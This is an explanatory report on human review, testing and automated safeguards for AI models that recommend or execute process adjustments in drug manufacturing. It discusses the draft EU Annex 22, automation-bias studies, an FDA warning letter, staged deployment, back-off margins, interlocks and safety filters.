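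Other objections concerned how models are rated. ISPE wanted EMA to keep ICH's term "impact", because companies already use it and EMA had not explained how "risk" relates to it. EMA's group defended "risk" as the broader concept, since it takes account of other controls that could limit the harm. EFPIA asked EMA to refer explicitly to V&V 40, whose logic the document already seemed to follow. Boehringer Ingelheim warned at the June meeting that companies might rate similar models differently without more systematic guidance, and Roche's low rating suggests that this concern is realistic.

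EMA had also said that companies should assess each model in isolation before considering it together with the other controls. EFPIA and ISPE asked EMA to drop the isolated assessment because a model's risk depends on its use. The glucose example supports their view, since the same reading error was harmless on a display but took the culture out of range when the model controlled the pump. Assessing the model together with the other controls is more useful because it can expose safeguards that are not independent. If the company checked its glucose model with a second model that used the same Raman probe, the film on the probe could cause errors in both.

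ISPE also noted that EMA expects evidence of how accurately a model predicts, but an optimisation algorithm chooses a setting and may not predict anything. This matters for AI controllers because predictive control needs both prediction and optimisation, and accurate predictions do not guarantee good choices. Even with a glucose model accurate to within 0.1 grams per litre, the culture could swing between too much and too little glucose if the controller reacted too strongly to each reading.

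## Oversight when AI recommends an adjustment

When a model only recommends changes, the company relies on a person to stop the bad ones. How well this works depends on what that person knows and can do when asked to approve a change, and on whether anyone later reviews the approvals as a group.

### What a person needs in order to refuse

In the glucose example, a film on the probe led the model to recommend running the feed pump at its maximum. To reject that recommendation, the operator needs data from a source other than the probe, such as the morning's laboratory result and a record of how much the pump has delivered. An operator who sees only the screen will probably approve the change, and reasonably so, because the cells appear to be running out of food.

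The operator also needs time to assess each suggestion. If one person looks after six bioreactors and the model makes a suggestion for each every ten minutes, that is 36 suggestions an hour, which leaves 100 seconds for each if the operator does nothing else. This is enough time to compare a reading with the last laboratory result, but not to take a new sample and wait for the result. A company can reduce the workload by having the model make a suggestion only when it differs meaningfully from the current setting.

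A competent operator understands both the process and the software. The operator has to know, or be able to work out, that these cells could not have consumed so much glucose so quickly. Training that covers only the approval screen would not teach this.

The operator needs the authority to refuse a recommended adjustment without asking a manager first, and refusing must leave the process in a safe state. Approval becomes the easier choice if it takes one click while every refusal requires a written justification.

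Regulators and industry bodies broadly agree on these conditions, though none gives much detail. *Annex 22*, a draft AI annex to the EU's GMP guide that the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) also put out for consultation, calls for adequate qualifications, defined responsibilities and an appropriate level of access. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, from IFPMA, the international trade association for research-based drug companies, adds that responsibility for the review should be firmly part of the reviewer's role. The software vendor Scilife advises companies to give reviewers the time and information to challenge a model's output.

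### Less testing in exchange for more supervision

The draft annex, still unfinished in November 2026, allows a company to test a model less if a person makes the final decision. Clause 3.3 applies when a model's output informs a human decision and "the effort to test such model has been diminished". The company must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process. An expert in the process is responsible for that description, and the company must approve it before acceptance testing starts.

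Clause 10.5 requires the company to keep records of the human review. This review may involve "a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model", following a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company tested the model.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes the arrangement as a trade in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. In Bhandari's experience, supervising the reviewer is the harder part, because most teams have had far more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

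Testing a model lightly and relying on an operator to review its suggestions may save less work than it seems to. Suppose a fully tested model would make a harmful suggestion once in 100 times, and a lightly tested one would make five in 100. The operator would have to catch 80% of the second model's harmful suggestions just to match the first model's rate. To show a catch rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence, the company could mix 14 harmful suggestions into a set of good ones, and the operator would have to catch all 14. For a catch rate of at least 90%, the operator would have to catch 29 out of 29. The company would also need to know that the model's error rate is 5% and not 10%, which is difficult after light testing.

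Relying on human review in place of full testing makes more sense when full testing is impossible. A company that makes five batches a year may not have enough data to test a model properly for many years, so careful human review may be the only way to use the model at all. A company whose model makes thousands of suggestions a year has enough data to test it properly and would do better to do so.

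Clause 4.3 requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If operators currently choose the settings, the company has to measure how well they do so before it can judge the model.

### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in settings such as aviation found that people acted on wrong advice and overlooked problems the system had failed to flag. Someone who reviews suggestions one at a time will find it hard to notice these missed problems, because they produce no suggestion to review.

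Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. Many GMP models may not count as high-risk under the Act. Even if the glucose operator had been aware of the bias, they would still have lacked a laboratory result.

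The best industrial evidence comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had workers from one shift inspect 200 product images each for defects, for a total of 9,600 assessments. All the workers saw the AI's quality score for each product, and some also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had located a possible defect. The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays each.

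| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Factory workers: correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Radiologists: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Radiologists: correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
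| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

Factory workers who saw only the score had lower balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on defective items and accuracy on faultless ones) than the AI would have had alone. They caught most of its mistakes, but did worse overall because they also overruled 6.5% of its correct predictions. If a model is right 95 times in 100, a reviewer who overrules it at these rates corrects about four errors and introduces about six. When AI recommends process adjustments, the equivalent mistake is to reject a good recommendation and leave a real disturbance uncorrected.

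The heatmap fixed both problems for the factory workers without slowing them down, since both groups took about five seconds per image. The radiologists became more accurate because they followed the AI's correct predictions more often, but the heatmap did not help them catch its errors. In an earlier experiment described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

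One likely reason for the difference is that a missing component is easy to see once a heatmap shows where to look, whereas a lung lesion can remain ambiguous. An impurity dissolved in a tank is harder to check than either because the operator cannot see it. For process adjustments, an independent measurement will probably help more than an explanation of the model's reasoning.

Experiments in process control are closer to the subject but have not tested bad advice. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant and 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed results from 87 of them. Two of the four groups had the same alarm system and on-screen procedures, and one of these two also had an AI system that detected faults early and listed the steps for recovery. In two simpler scenarios, a failure of pressure control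 and a failure of the nitrogen supply, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster and set off fewer alarms. In the third, where the reactor was at risk of overheating and many alarms went off at once, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The benefit of AI was therefore least visible when operators were under most pressure, although with 21 people in each of these two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

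*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that suggested a value for a control, much like a setpoint recommendation, which the operator then entered by hand. Among 47 participants, mostly students, those with the AI responded faster and reported a lower workload, but scored lower on situational awareness. Eye tracking showed that they concentrated more on the suggestion than on the written procedure. The two groups brought the plant back to a safe state about equally well. The paper is inconsistent about overall performance, since its results section says the group without AI did better and its discussion says that group did worse.

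The larger limitation is that Abbas and colleagues assumed the AI's suggested value was best and counted any departure from it as operator error. This measures how closely people follow advice, so it cannot show whether they would reject bad advice. The two studies also used the same simulated plant and shared several researchers, so together they provide weaker evidence than two independent studies would.

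Evidence from other fields gives some idea of what affects how well people review AI recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. This is a good reason to make rejecting a recommended adjustment as quick as approving it.

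Motivation and expertise also seem to affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs, and all four studies that did not find it were of this kind. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The odds of following wrong AI advice on easy items were about 60% lower in the West Point sample, after adjustment for age, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds.

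A manufacturer's operators may still accept wrong recommendations, even though they are trained and have a stake in the outcome. The radiologists were also experts doing a realistic task, and they went along with 40% to 50% of the AI's wrong predictions. Some might have made the same mistakes without AI, so automation bias may not explain all of these errors. The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites one experiment where people under time pressure relied on automation more and another where they relied on it less.

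A company needs to know what share of bad setpoint suggestions its own operators would catch. None of these figures provides that, so the company will have to measure it, preferably in a simulator or in training, where a missed error cannot spoil a batch.

### Errors that no single review can catch

A careful reviewer can miss an error that does not show in any single suggestion. Bhandari advised a European drug company that had built an AI tool to classify deviations. The tool read the description of an incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk level and content for the corrective action. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable.

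During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client sorted several months of results by site and found that one site's deviations were always rated low or medium, though some should have been rated high risk. The model's training data came from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When the model didn't find terms it had learned, such as "sterile", it rated the incident low or medium. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

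The quality team understandably missed this. If one deviation in ten at the packaging site is really high risk, five in a row without a high rating would happen by luck 59% of the time. That probability falls below 5% only after 29 in a row without a high rating. At five deviations a month, that takes about six months, and only someone who looks at the site's results together would notice.

A model that recommends settings can fail in the same way. In the invented process that normally runs at 64°C for six hours, the model might suggest raising the temperature by a quarter of a degree for each new batch because the yield improves slightly. Each step adds only 0.004 percentage points to the predicted impurity, and few operators would object. After 20 batches the process is running at 69°C. It is still inside the stricter design space, but predicted impurity has risen from 0.16% to 0.24% and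 the chance of a failed batch from almost nothing to about 3%. A reviewer who compares each suggestion only with the previous batch will never see a large change, so the review also has to compare it with the original target.

Aggregate review can also reveal errors in the model's predictions. Suppose the model underestimates impurity by 0.02 percentage points in one of a company's tanks. Individual batches vary by about 0.03 percentage points, so nobody could detect the error from one result. Over 25 batches, the random variation in the average shrinks to about 0.006, which makes the error easy to see.

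This works only if someone sorts the results by the right categories. The draft annex suggests dividing a model's inputs into subgroups before testing, for example by site, equipment or material, and the same subgroups are a sensible starting point for later reviews. It also expects companies to check regularly whether the input data are still the kind the model was meant for. Either measure could have exposed the packaging site's problem earlier if the company had treated that site as a separate group.

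### What the operator should see

The reviewer's job is easier if each suggestion comes with the information needed to challenge it. The table shows what a screen might display if the model proposed raising the temperature from 64 to 68°C for a six-hour batch.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Position in the design space | (T − 60)(t − 4) would rise from 8 to 16; the limit is 18.8 |
| Predicted effect | Impurity rises from 0.16% to 0.23%; the limit is 0.30% |
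| Uncertainty | About a 0.8% chance of exceeding the limit |
| Reasons | The latest delivery of starting material is reacting more slowly than usual |
| Independent evidence | Laboratory sample taken two hours ago, with its result |
| If the model is unsure | "Undecided": no suggestion, and the reason why |

Separately from the model, the software should use the registered formula to calculate where each suggestion falls in the design space, and block any that falls outside it. This lets the operator focus on whether the change is a good idea. The distance to the boundary is also useful, because a suggestion only just inside deserves a closer look.

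The stated chance is only as accurate as the formula. If the production tank's true coefficient were 0.010, the chance would be about 9% instead of 0.8%. The company should therefore account for the model's own uncertainty when calculating the chance, and periodically check that batches with a stated 1% risk fail about 1% of the time.

The draft annex requires companies to record which features of the data drove a model's decisions during testing, and to review them before approving the test results. It does not clearly require the same for every suggestion during production. Showing operators the reasons for a suggestion is still worthwhile if they can check them. For example, an operator can compare "The latest delivery is reacting slowly" with a laboratory result, but cannot do the same with a bar chart of 40 weighted sensor signals.

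The "undecided" option comes from the same draft, under which companies should consider it when a model's confidence is very low. It was written for prediction and classification, but it suits recommendations too. The procedure has to state what happens after an "undecided" result. Keeping the current setting is often safe, but not if the cells in a bioreactor have just doubled their glucose consumption. In that case, the operator should take a sample.

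### Tracking acceptances and overrides

A company can easily count how often operators accept a model's suggestions, but the count is hard to interpret. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs that operators rely too much on a model. The simplest is an acceptance rate higher than the model's accuracy. If 190 of 200 suggestions are good and the operators accept 198, they must have accepted at least eight bad ones.

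A lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that operators are catching bad suggestions. If ten of 200 suggestions are bad, operators who accept 190 might have rejected all ten bad ones, or they might have accepted all ten and rejected ten good ones. The company needs to measure separately the share of good suggestions that operators accept and the share of bad suggestions they reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* likewise argues that tests of people who work with AI have to measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

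Agreement is also hard to interpret, because an operator who accepts a suggestion may have been about to do the same thing anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore looks only at cases where a person's first decision differed from the AI's, and calculates how often the person switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong. A manufacturer could do the same on a sample of batches by having operators enter their preferred setting before the suggestion appears. This takes extra time, but it also keeps operators in practice at choosing settings.

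In production, the company often can't tell whether an operator was right to accept or refuse a suggestion. When an operator refuses one, the company never finds out what the change would have done, and a bad suggestion that is accepted may still produce a passing batch. The company can ask an experienced engineer to judge a random sample of suggestions afterwards without seeing what the operator decided. It should also track trends such as the share of suggestions that operators override. If that share falls from one in 20 to almost none, the model may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking. A simulator session with planted errors would help to tell which.

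### The quality unit and the Qualified Person

The checks that the law assigns to others still apply after the operator approves a recommended adjustment. In the United States, sections 211.22 and 211.100 of the GMP regulations set out much of the quality unit's role. As FDA applied them in a 2026 warning letter, the unit must ensure that procedures exist and staff follow them, that production and process controls are adequate, and that someone reviews the batch records before release. Section 211.100 also requires the company to validate its process before distributing the product.

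The quality unit should approve the procedure for using a model that recommends settings, including the limits on what the model can suggest and the grounds on which operators must refuse a suggestion. The unit does not have to approve each suggestion within those limits. When it reviews the batch record, it should be able to see what the model suggested, which model version was in use, what the operator decided and why. If the record contained only the final setting, the unit could not tell whether the operator had rightly refused a suggestion or carelessly approved one.

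In the European Union, the Qualified Person certifies that each batch was made and checked in accordance with GMP and the marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person can rely on the company's quality system for much of this instead of repeating every check. Certification comes after all the adjustments, too late to prevent a bad one, and a single batch record would not reveal a slow drift over 20 batches. The Qualified Person therefore needs the results of the aggregate reviews as well as the batch record.

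### FDA's warning letter of April 2026

FDA has already warned a drug manufacturer that relied too heavily on AI, although the case involved documents, not process settings. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter FDA sent to a small maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, after an October 2025 inspection. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

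Under the heading "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing", FDA wrote that the company had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The company had not properly reviewed these documents, which FDA cited as a violation of section 211.22(c). It had also distributed products without validating its process. When inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. This is the second kind of automation bias, in which people overlook what the system does not flag. A reviewer of the agent's documents could have caught the omission only if they already knew the rules.

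The company had stopped production by the time FDA sent its warning letter. If it resumes and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA also advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), earlier FDA warning letters about AI concerned whether the AI system was itself a medical device.

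The clearance requirement is probably narrower than its literal wording, which would send every suggested setpoint to the quality unit. That would be unworkable for a model that makes 36 suggestions an hour. The letter is addressed to one company with no functioning quality system, and its examples are procedures and specifications. The literal reading would also conflict with FDA's 2025 draft guidance on in-process controls, which leaves minor adjustments within approved limits to production staff. A manufacturer that wants its operators to approve a model's suggestions can rely on the draft guidance's approach, but it should have the quality unit's written approval of the limits before the model makes its first suggestion.

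## Tests and limits when AI executes an adjustment

When a model executes its own adjustments, nobody can reject a bad one before it reaches the process, so the company has to find the model's faults before putting it into use and add automatic checks that run during each batch. Europe's draft annex on AI covers the testing in some detail, although much of it is better suited to models that classify or predict than to models that control a process. The automatic checks come mostly from ordinary control engineering, with some support from guidelines on continuous manufacturing.

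### Proof before use

The draft annex, which EMA's inspectors wrote with PIC/S, applies to static models with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model that sets a reaction temperature would normally have such an impact. The model must also be deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs. A frozen predictive controller can meet this condition, provided its optimiser does not start each search from a random point.

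The company begins testing by describing the intended use in detail, including the data the model will receive, rare variations in that data, and inputs that could be wrong. For the invented heating process, these might include a delivery that reacts unusually slowly and a thermometer that reads two degrees low. The company then chooses performance measures and sets acceptance criteria, which can differ between subgroups such as sites or materials. Under clause 4.3, the controller must also perform at least as well as the method it replaces.

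That last rule can require a lot of evidence. If 99% of batches pass under the fixed recipe, a company that counted only passes and failures would need 299 passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the controller does at least as well. It would need far fewer batches if it used the impurity measurements. If 20 batches averaged 0.16% impurity with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, and the results followed a normal distribution, the company could be 95% confident that at least 99% of batches were below about 0.26%, which is within the 0.30% limit. The 20 batches would have to cover the conditions in which the controller will work, including the difficult ones.

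The draft requires companies to keep test data strictly separate from development. If the company sets aside part of an existing data pool for testing, it must do so before training starts, and the developers must never have had access to that part. The draft also requires the company to restrict and log access to the test data, keep no copies elsewhere, and record how often it has used the data. Employees who have seen the test data should not help to train the same model. If the company is too small for that, they may help only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data.

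Without these precautions, a team can overstate a model's accuracy without falsifying anything. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a model on the same 100 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 95% by luck, and reporting only that score would overstate the model's accuracy.

The company writes a test plan in advance and must justify any departure from it, any failed criterion and any test data it leaves out. The review of influential features that the draft describes could show that a controller's proposed temperature depends heavily on the batch number, which has no chemical meaning and probably stands in for something else that changed over time.

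An "undecided" result is harder to handle when the model executes its own changes. A person can judge an item that a classifier marks "undecided", but the steam valve has to be in some position even when a controller's model returns that result. The company therefore also has to decide what happens to the process in that case.

According to Pharmaceutical Online, the draft drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA said in February 2026 that it expected a final document by the end of the year. The testing clauses may therefore still change.

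### Why a controller is harder to test than a classifier

The draft's examples of performance measures are for a model that accepts or rejects products. They include sensitivity (the share of defective items the model rejects) and specificity (the share of good items it accepts). These measures suit a camera that inspects vials, because each vial is either defective or not, and the camera's result for one vial does not affect the next. A company can therefore test the camera on thousands of stored images.

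A controller usually has no single correct setting to choose, since several temperatures, for example, may give a good batch. Its actions also change the measurements it receives later. Records of past batches show what happened at the settings operators chose, but not what would have happened at the controller's settings.

Controllers for the glucose pump could use the same glucose model, and get the same score for predicting recorded data, but control glucose differently. Suppose glucose is 0.1 grams per litre below target, and the controller receives an accurate reading every hour, but each reading is already an hour old. A controller that corrects a quarter of the measured gap each hour brings glucose back smoothly, to within 0.02 grams per litre of the target after five hours. A controller that corrects the whole gap each hour makes the same correction twice, because the second reading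 dates from before the first correction took effect. Glucose overshoots by 0.1 grams per litre, the controller corrects twice in the other direction, and the swings continue indefinitely. If it corrected more than the whole gap, the swings would grow.

The company therefore has to test the controller and the process together. The obvious first step is a simulation in which each action changes the next measurement, but clause 5.6 of the draft does not recommend generated test data and requires companies to fully justify any use of it. The clause gives generative AI as an example, but its wording is broad enough to include simulated batches. A company could reasonably use simulation to look for faults and keep real batches for the final acceptance test.

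A simulation can also contain the same errors as the controller. If both use a coefficient of 0.008 in the impurity formula when the true value is 0.010, the simulated batches will look fine while real ones fail. The company should therefore test the controller in altered simulations, for example with coefficients from 0.006 to 0.012, delayed readings and a drifting thermometer. A separately built simulation is better still. Eglovitch reports that FDA has sometimes built its own models when assessing an application and calibrated them with the company's experimental data.

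Useful measures of a controller include how far quality departs from target after a disturbance, how long quality takes to recover, and how often the controller reaches one of its limits. The company can run the fixed recipe through the same disturbances to see whether the controller does better. Regulators have said little about how much of this testing is enough. At EMA's *2nd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting* (2024), the Research Center of Pharmaceutical Engineering (RCPE) said that it had decided for itself which experiments and how much data it needed to validate its model-based controls, and that guidance would help.

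### Releasing the controller in stages

No single test covers everything, so a cautious company gives the controller more control over the process in stages. These stages fit the draft annex's requirement that the company test a model before using it, though the annex doesn't prescribe them.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Swings, poor recovery from disturbances, programming errors | Anything the simulation leaves out |
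| Running alongside the real process without acting | Faulty data connections, implausible proposals, unfamiliar inputs | The effects of the controller's own actions |
| Recommending | How the real process responds to approved proposals | Faults in proposals that operators reject |
| Executing within narrow limits | How the controller and process behave together | Behaviour in the rest of the design space |

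Running the AI alongside the process without letting it make changes is inexpensive and carries almost no risk to the product, but a long, trouble-free period can give false reassurance. The controller that corrected the whole glucose gap would propose a sensible feed rate every hour. It would cause no swings during this test because the pump would be following someone else's decisions.

The recommendation stage partly fixes this, because the proposals that operators accept are applied to the process. The company also learns how operators disagree with the controller. It should check rejected proposals with particular care, since no operator will stop similar ones in the next stage.

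In the last stage, the company sets limits so narrow that even a badly wrong controller could do little harm. For the heating process, it might fix the time at six hours and let the controller set the temperature between 63 and 65°C. At 65°C the formula predicts 0.18% impurity, and even with a coefficient of 0.010 it would predict only 0.20%. With the usual scatter between batches, fewer than one batch in 2,000 would then fail.

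These batches test the software and its connections well but the chemistry poorly. A one-degree change moves the predicted impurity by 0.016 percentage points, about half the ordinary scatter between batches. The company would have to widen the limits gradually to learn whether the model is right about hotter conditions. It should write down beforehand which results would justify each widening and which would return the controller to an earlier stage.

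RCPE followed a shorter version of this sequence on an industrial line that turns powder into tablets. It designed its control algorithms in simulation, then tested and tuned them on the real line. Finally, it introduced selected disturbances and compared the results with the line's standard operation. Introducing disturbances deliberately is useful because a few weeks of normal production may contain none.

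### How much distance to keep from the boundary

Before letting the controller use more of the design space, the company has to decide how close the operating target may be to a limit. Engineers call this distance the back-off. It allows for errors and variation that would otherwise carry the process over the limit.

Take an eight-hour batch and the stricter boundary, where (T − 60)(t − 4) can be at most 18.8. The highest permitted temperature is 60 + 18.8/4, or 64.7°C. Suppose the actual temperature varies from batch to batch around its target with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. If the target were 64.7°C, half the batches would run outside the design space. To keep 95% of them inside, the company needs a one-sided allowance of 1.645 standard deviations:

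target = 64.7 − 1.645 × 0.5 ≈ 63.9°C

The 18.8 boundary allows for scatter in the impurity but assumes that the batch runs at the stated temperature. The back-off covers the chance that it doesn't. If the scatter of 0.03 percentage points excludes the effect of temperature variation, about 7% of batches with a target of 64.7°C would fail the impurity test, compared with just over 1% at a target of 63.9°C.

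The company can apply the same 0.8-degree allowance at every reaction time by giving the controller a tighter rule than the registered one:

(T − 59.2)(t − 4) ≤ 18.8

Better temperature control allows a target closer to the limit. If the standard deviation fell to 0.2°C, the back-off for an eight-hour batch would shrink to about 0.3°C and the target could rise to 64.4°C. However, back-off for random variation does not protect against a constant error. For example, an allowance of 0.8°C is not enough if the thermometer reads 2°C low.

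Companies also need to allow for errors in the model. *Stage 8* of a guide from CMAC, a UK research centre for medicines manufacturing, advises them to assess how a model's uncertainty could affect control decisions. At EMA's 2023 meeting, the software company Körber Pharma said that a common mistake is to estimate this uncertainty with a confidence interval for the average prediction. That interval shrinks towards zero as the company adds data, even though individual batches continue to vary. Körber considered such intervals far too narrow for predicting future performance and recommended tolerance intervals, which include the variation between batches.

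Merck has used this kind of allowance in a commercial process. *Development and Use of a Residence Time Distribution (RTD) Model Control Strategy* (Hurley, Tantuccio and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses live upstream data to predict the drug concentration further down a continuous tablet line. To build the model, the researchers added 100 grams of extra drug to the first blender, or 30 grams to the second, and measured how it spread. They repeated this at different blender speeds and at flows from 15 to 90 kilograms an hour. Merck then used the criteria for validating the model to tighten the ordinary in-process control limits, and regulators accepted the strategy. For example, if a hypothetical product could range from 90% to 110% of its target and the model could be wrong by three percentage points, the company would act at 93% and 107%.

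### One adjustment, check by check

International guidelines already accept that software can adjust a process without approval of each adjustment. EMA's *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023) defines "active process controls" as systems that automatically adjust a process to keep its output within a desired range. A company that uses them describes in its application where they act and, where relevant, their limits of acceptability.

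Suppose the heating process has a controller that is allowed to use most of the design space. It starts a batch at 64°C, with a planned time of six hours. After two hours, a spectrometer in the tank shows that the reaction is slower than usual, and the controller proposes 67°C for the remaining four hours. The table shows the checks the proposal could go through.

| Check | Result for this proposal | Response to a failure |
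|---|---|---|
| Are the sensors plausible? | Two thermometers agree to within 0.3°C | Keep the current setpoint and alert an operator |
| Do the inputs resemble the training data? | Yes, individually and in combination | Stop using the model |
| Is the predicted quality acceptable? | Impurity 0.21%, with a 0.2% chance of failing; the company allows 1% | Reject the proposal |
| Is the setting inside the tighter rule? | (67 − 59.2)(6 − 4) = 15.6; the limit is 18.8 | Replace or reject the proposal |
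| Is the change small enough? | No: 3°C, when the limit is 2°C an hour | Reduce the new setpoint to 66°C |
| Has an independent interlock tripped? | No: a separate thermometer reads below 69°C | Cut off the heating |

The temperature controller therefore receives a setpoint of 66°C. An hour later, the model can ask for more if the reaction is still slow.

For the first check, an example in ICH Q13 uses dual temperature probes at selected points in a reactor. If the two probes disagree, there is no way to tell from their readings alone which is wrong, so the safe response is to stop making changes until someone finds the faulty one. Software can also look for readings that never change, or that rise faster than a tank of that size could heat up.

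The second check must cover combinations of inputs. Suppose two measurements usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the batch is unremarkable. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, each is still within its normal range, but the training data probably contain nothing like it. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, is 1.5 in the first case and 6.7 in the second. The draft annex calls only for regular monitoring of inputs, but a company would want to repeat this check before every adjustment if the model can act within minutes. Even then, the check cannot detect a contaminant that none of the instruments measures.

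The quality prediction and the design space check both treat the batch as if it had been at 67°C from the start. This overstates the impurity if a hotter batch always forms more of it, but it avoids applying a formula from constant-temperature experiments to a batch whose temperature changes. The design space check should run in a separate program that uses the registered formula, not the learned model. Otherwise one error in the model could cause both a bad proposal and its approval.

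Limits on the size and speed of changes give the other controls time to work. When a film on the probe made the glucose reading too low, the pump ran at up to 2 litres an hour and took the culture out of range overnight. If the company had capped the automated feed at 0.75 litres an hour, glucose would have risen from 4 to only about 5 grams per litre by the 8 a.m. laboratory test. The same cap would also have allowed enough feed if the cells had doubled their consumption at 6 p.m., because glucose would have fallen to about 3 by morning, still within the approved range of 2 to 6. A company can look for a limit like this by simulating both a false low reading and a real rise in consumption.

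An interlock is a separate device that forces the equipment into a safe state regardless of the controller's commands. It should have its own sensor and logic, and the AI software should not be able to change its settings. A single temperature limit does not fit a curved design space, where the maximum temperature depends on batch length. A cut-off at 69°C suits a six-hour batch, for which the registered boundary is 69.4°C, but an eight-hour batch would already be outside the boundary at 65°C. The company would have to set the interlock for each batch's planned length or use one low limit for all batches.

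A check on a controller can lose its independence when both rely on the same instrument. In ICH's example of a continuous reaction, an instrument near the reactor outlet measures how much of an intermediate is left, and a feedback controller uses the result to adjust the flow of the other ingredient. The same instrument measures impurities and helps decide when to divert material. A fault in it could therefore cause errors in both the controller's adjustments and the check on them. The example also includes purity tests after crystallisation, which could catch such a fault later.

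### Replacing an unsafe action

When a proposed setting would break a limit, the software can reject it and keep the current setting, or replace it with a permitted one. A safety filter replaces it, finding the permitted setting closest to the proposal and sending that to the equipment. If the proposal is already permitted, the filter sends it unchanged.

Suppose that, before a batch starts, the controller proposes 68°C for eight hours. Under the tighter rule, (68 − 59.2)(8 − 4) is 35.2, almost twice the limit. "Closest" has no meaning until the company decides how to compare degrees with hours. If it treats the whole ten-degree range as equal to the whole four-hour range, the filter minimises

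((T − 68)/10)² + ((t − 8)/4)²

while keeping (T − 59.2)(t − 4) at or below 18.8. The answer is about 65.2°C for 7.1 hours. If the company lets the filter change only the temperature, the answer is 63.9°C for eight hours. If it lets the filter change only the time, the answer is 68°C for 6.1 hours. All three settings obey the rule, but they may give different yields, so process experts need to help choose the definition of distance.

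A filter that acts during a batch also has to account for what happens after each action. Suppose the company has approved 68°C for 6.1 hours and the tank takes half an hour to cool. If the filter starts cooling at 6.1 hours, it will be too late, because impurity continues to form while the mixture is hot. If it counts the cooling period as time at full temperature, it has to start cooling at 5.6 hours. In general, the filter should allow an action only if the process can still reach a safe state afterwards.

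The controller also needs to receive the setting that the filter applied. If its calculations use 68°C when the filter has set the tank to 65.2°C, it may treat the slower reaction as a new problem and request still more heat. A controller that adds up past errors is particularly prone to this.

The main argument against a filter is that it can hide a fault. If the model proposes a setting that is wildly wrong, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted setting, which is still based on the wrong proposal and lies at the edge of what the company allows. A filter is most useful for small corrections. When a correction is large, it is safer to stop using the model and have someone investigate. The company should also count the corrections, because a controller that needs one in every batch has probably not learned where the limits are.

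### Fallback and diversion

Any of these checks can lead the company to stop using the model to control the process, so it needs another control method ready. Under Q13, the application includes a contingency plan for when a model is unavailable. The obvious choice is the old fixed recipe, which has a production record and is familiar to staff.

If the software fails, returning to the old recipe can be the wrong choice when the controller was compensating for a problem with the batch. In the first heated-tank example, a delivery of raw material contained an acid residue, and the company kept impurity at 0.15% by running the batch at 50°C for 7.8 hours. If the software failed at the start of that batch and the system returned to 60°C for four hours, impurity would reach 0.30%, above the 0.2% limit. The company should therefore choose a fallback before each batch begins, using the same information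 about the raw material that the controller uses. For this batch, the fallback would be to stay at 50°C.

Manual control is another possibility, but only if someone present still knows how to do it. Operators who have watched a controller for two years may be out of practice. The company can schedule occasional batches under manual control or have operators rehearse the switch to manual control in a simulator.

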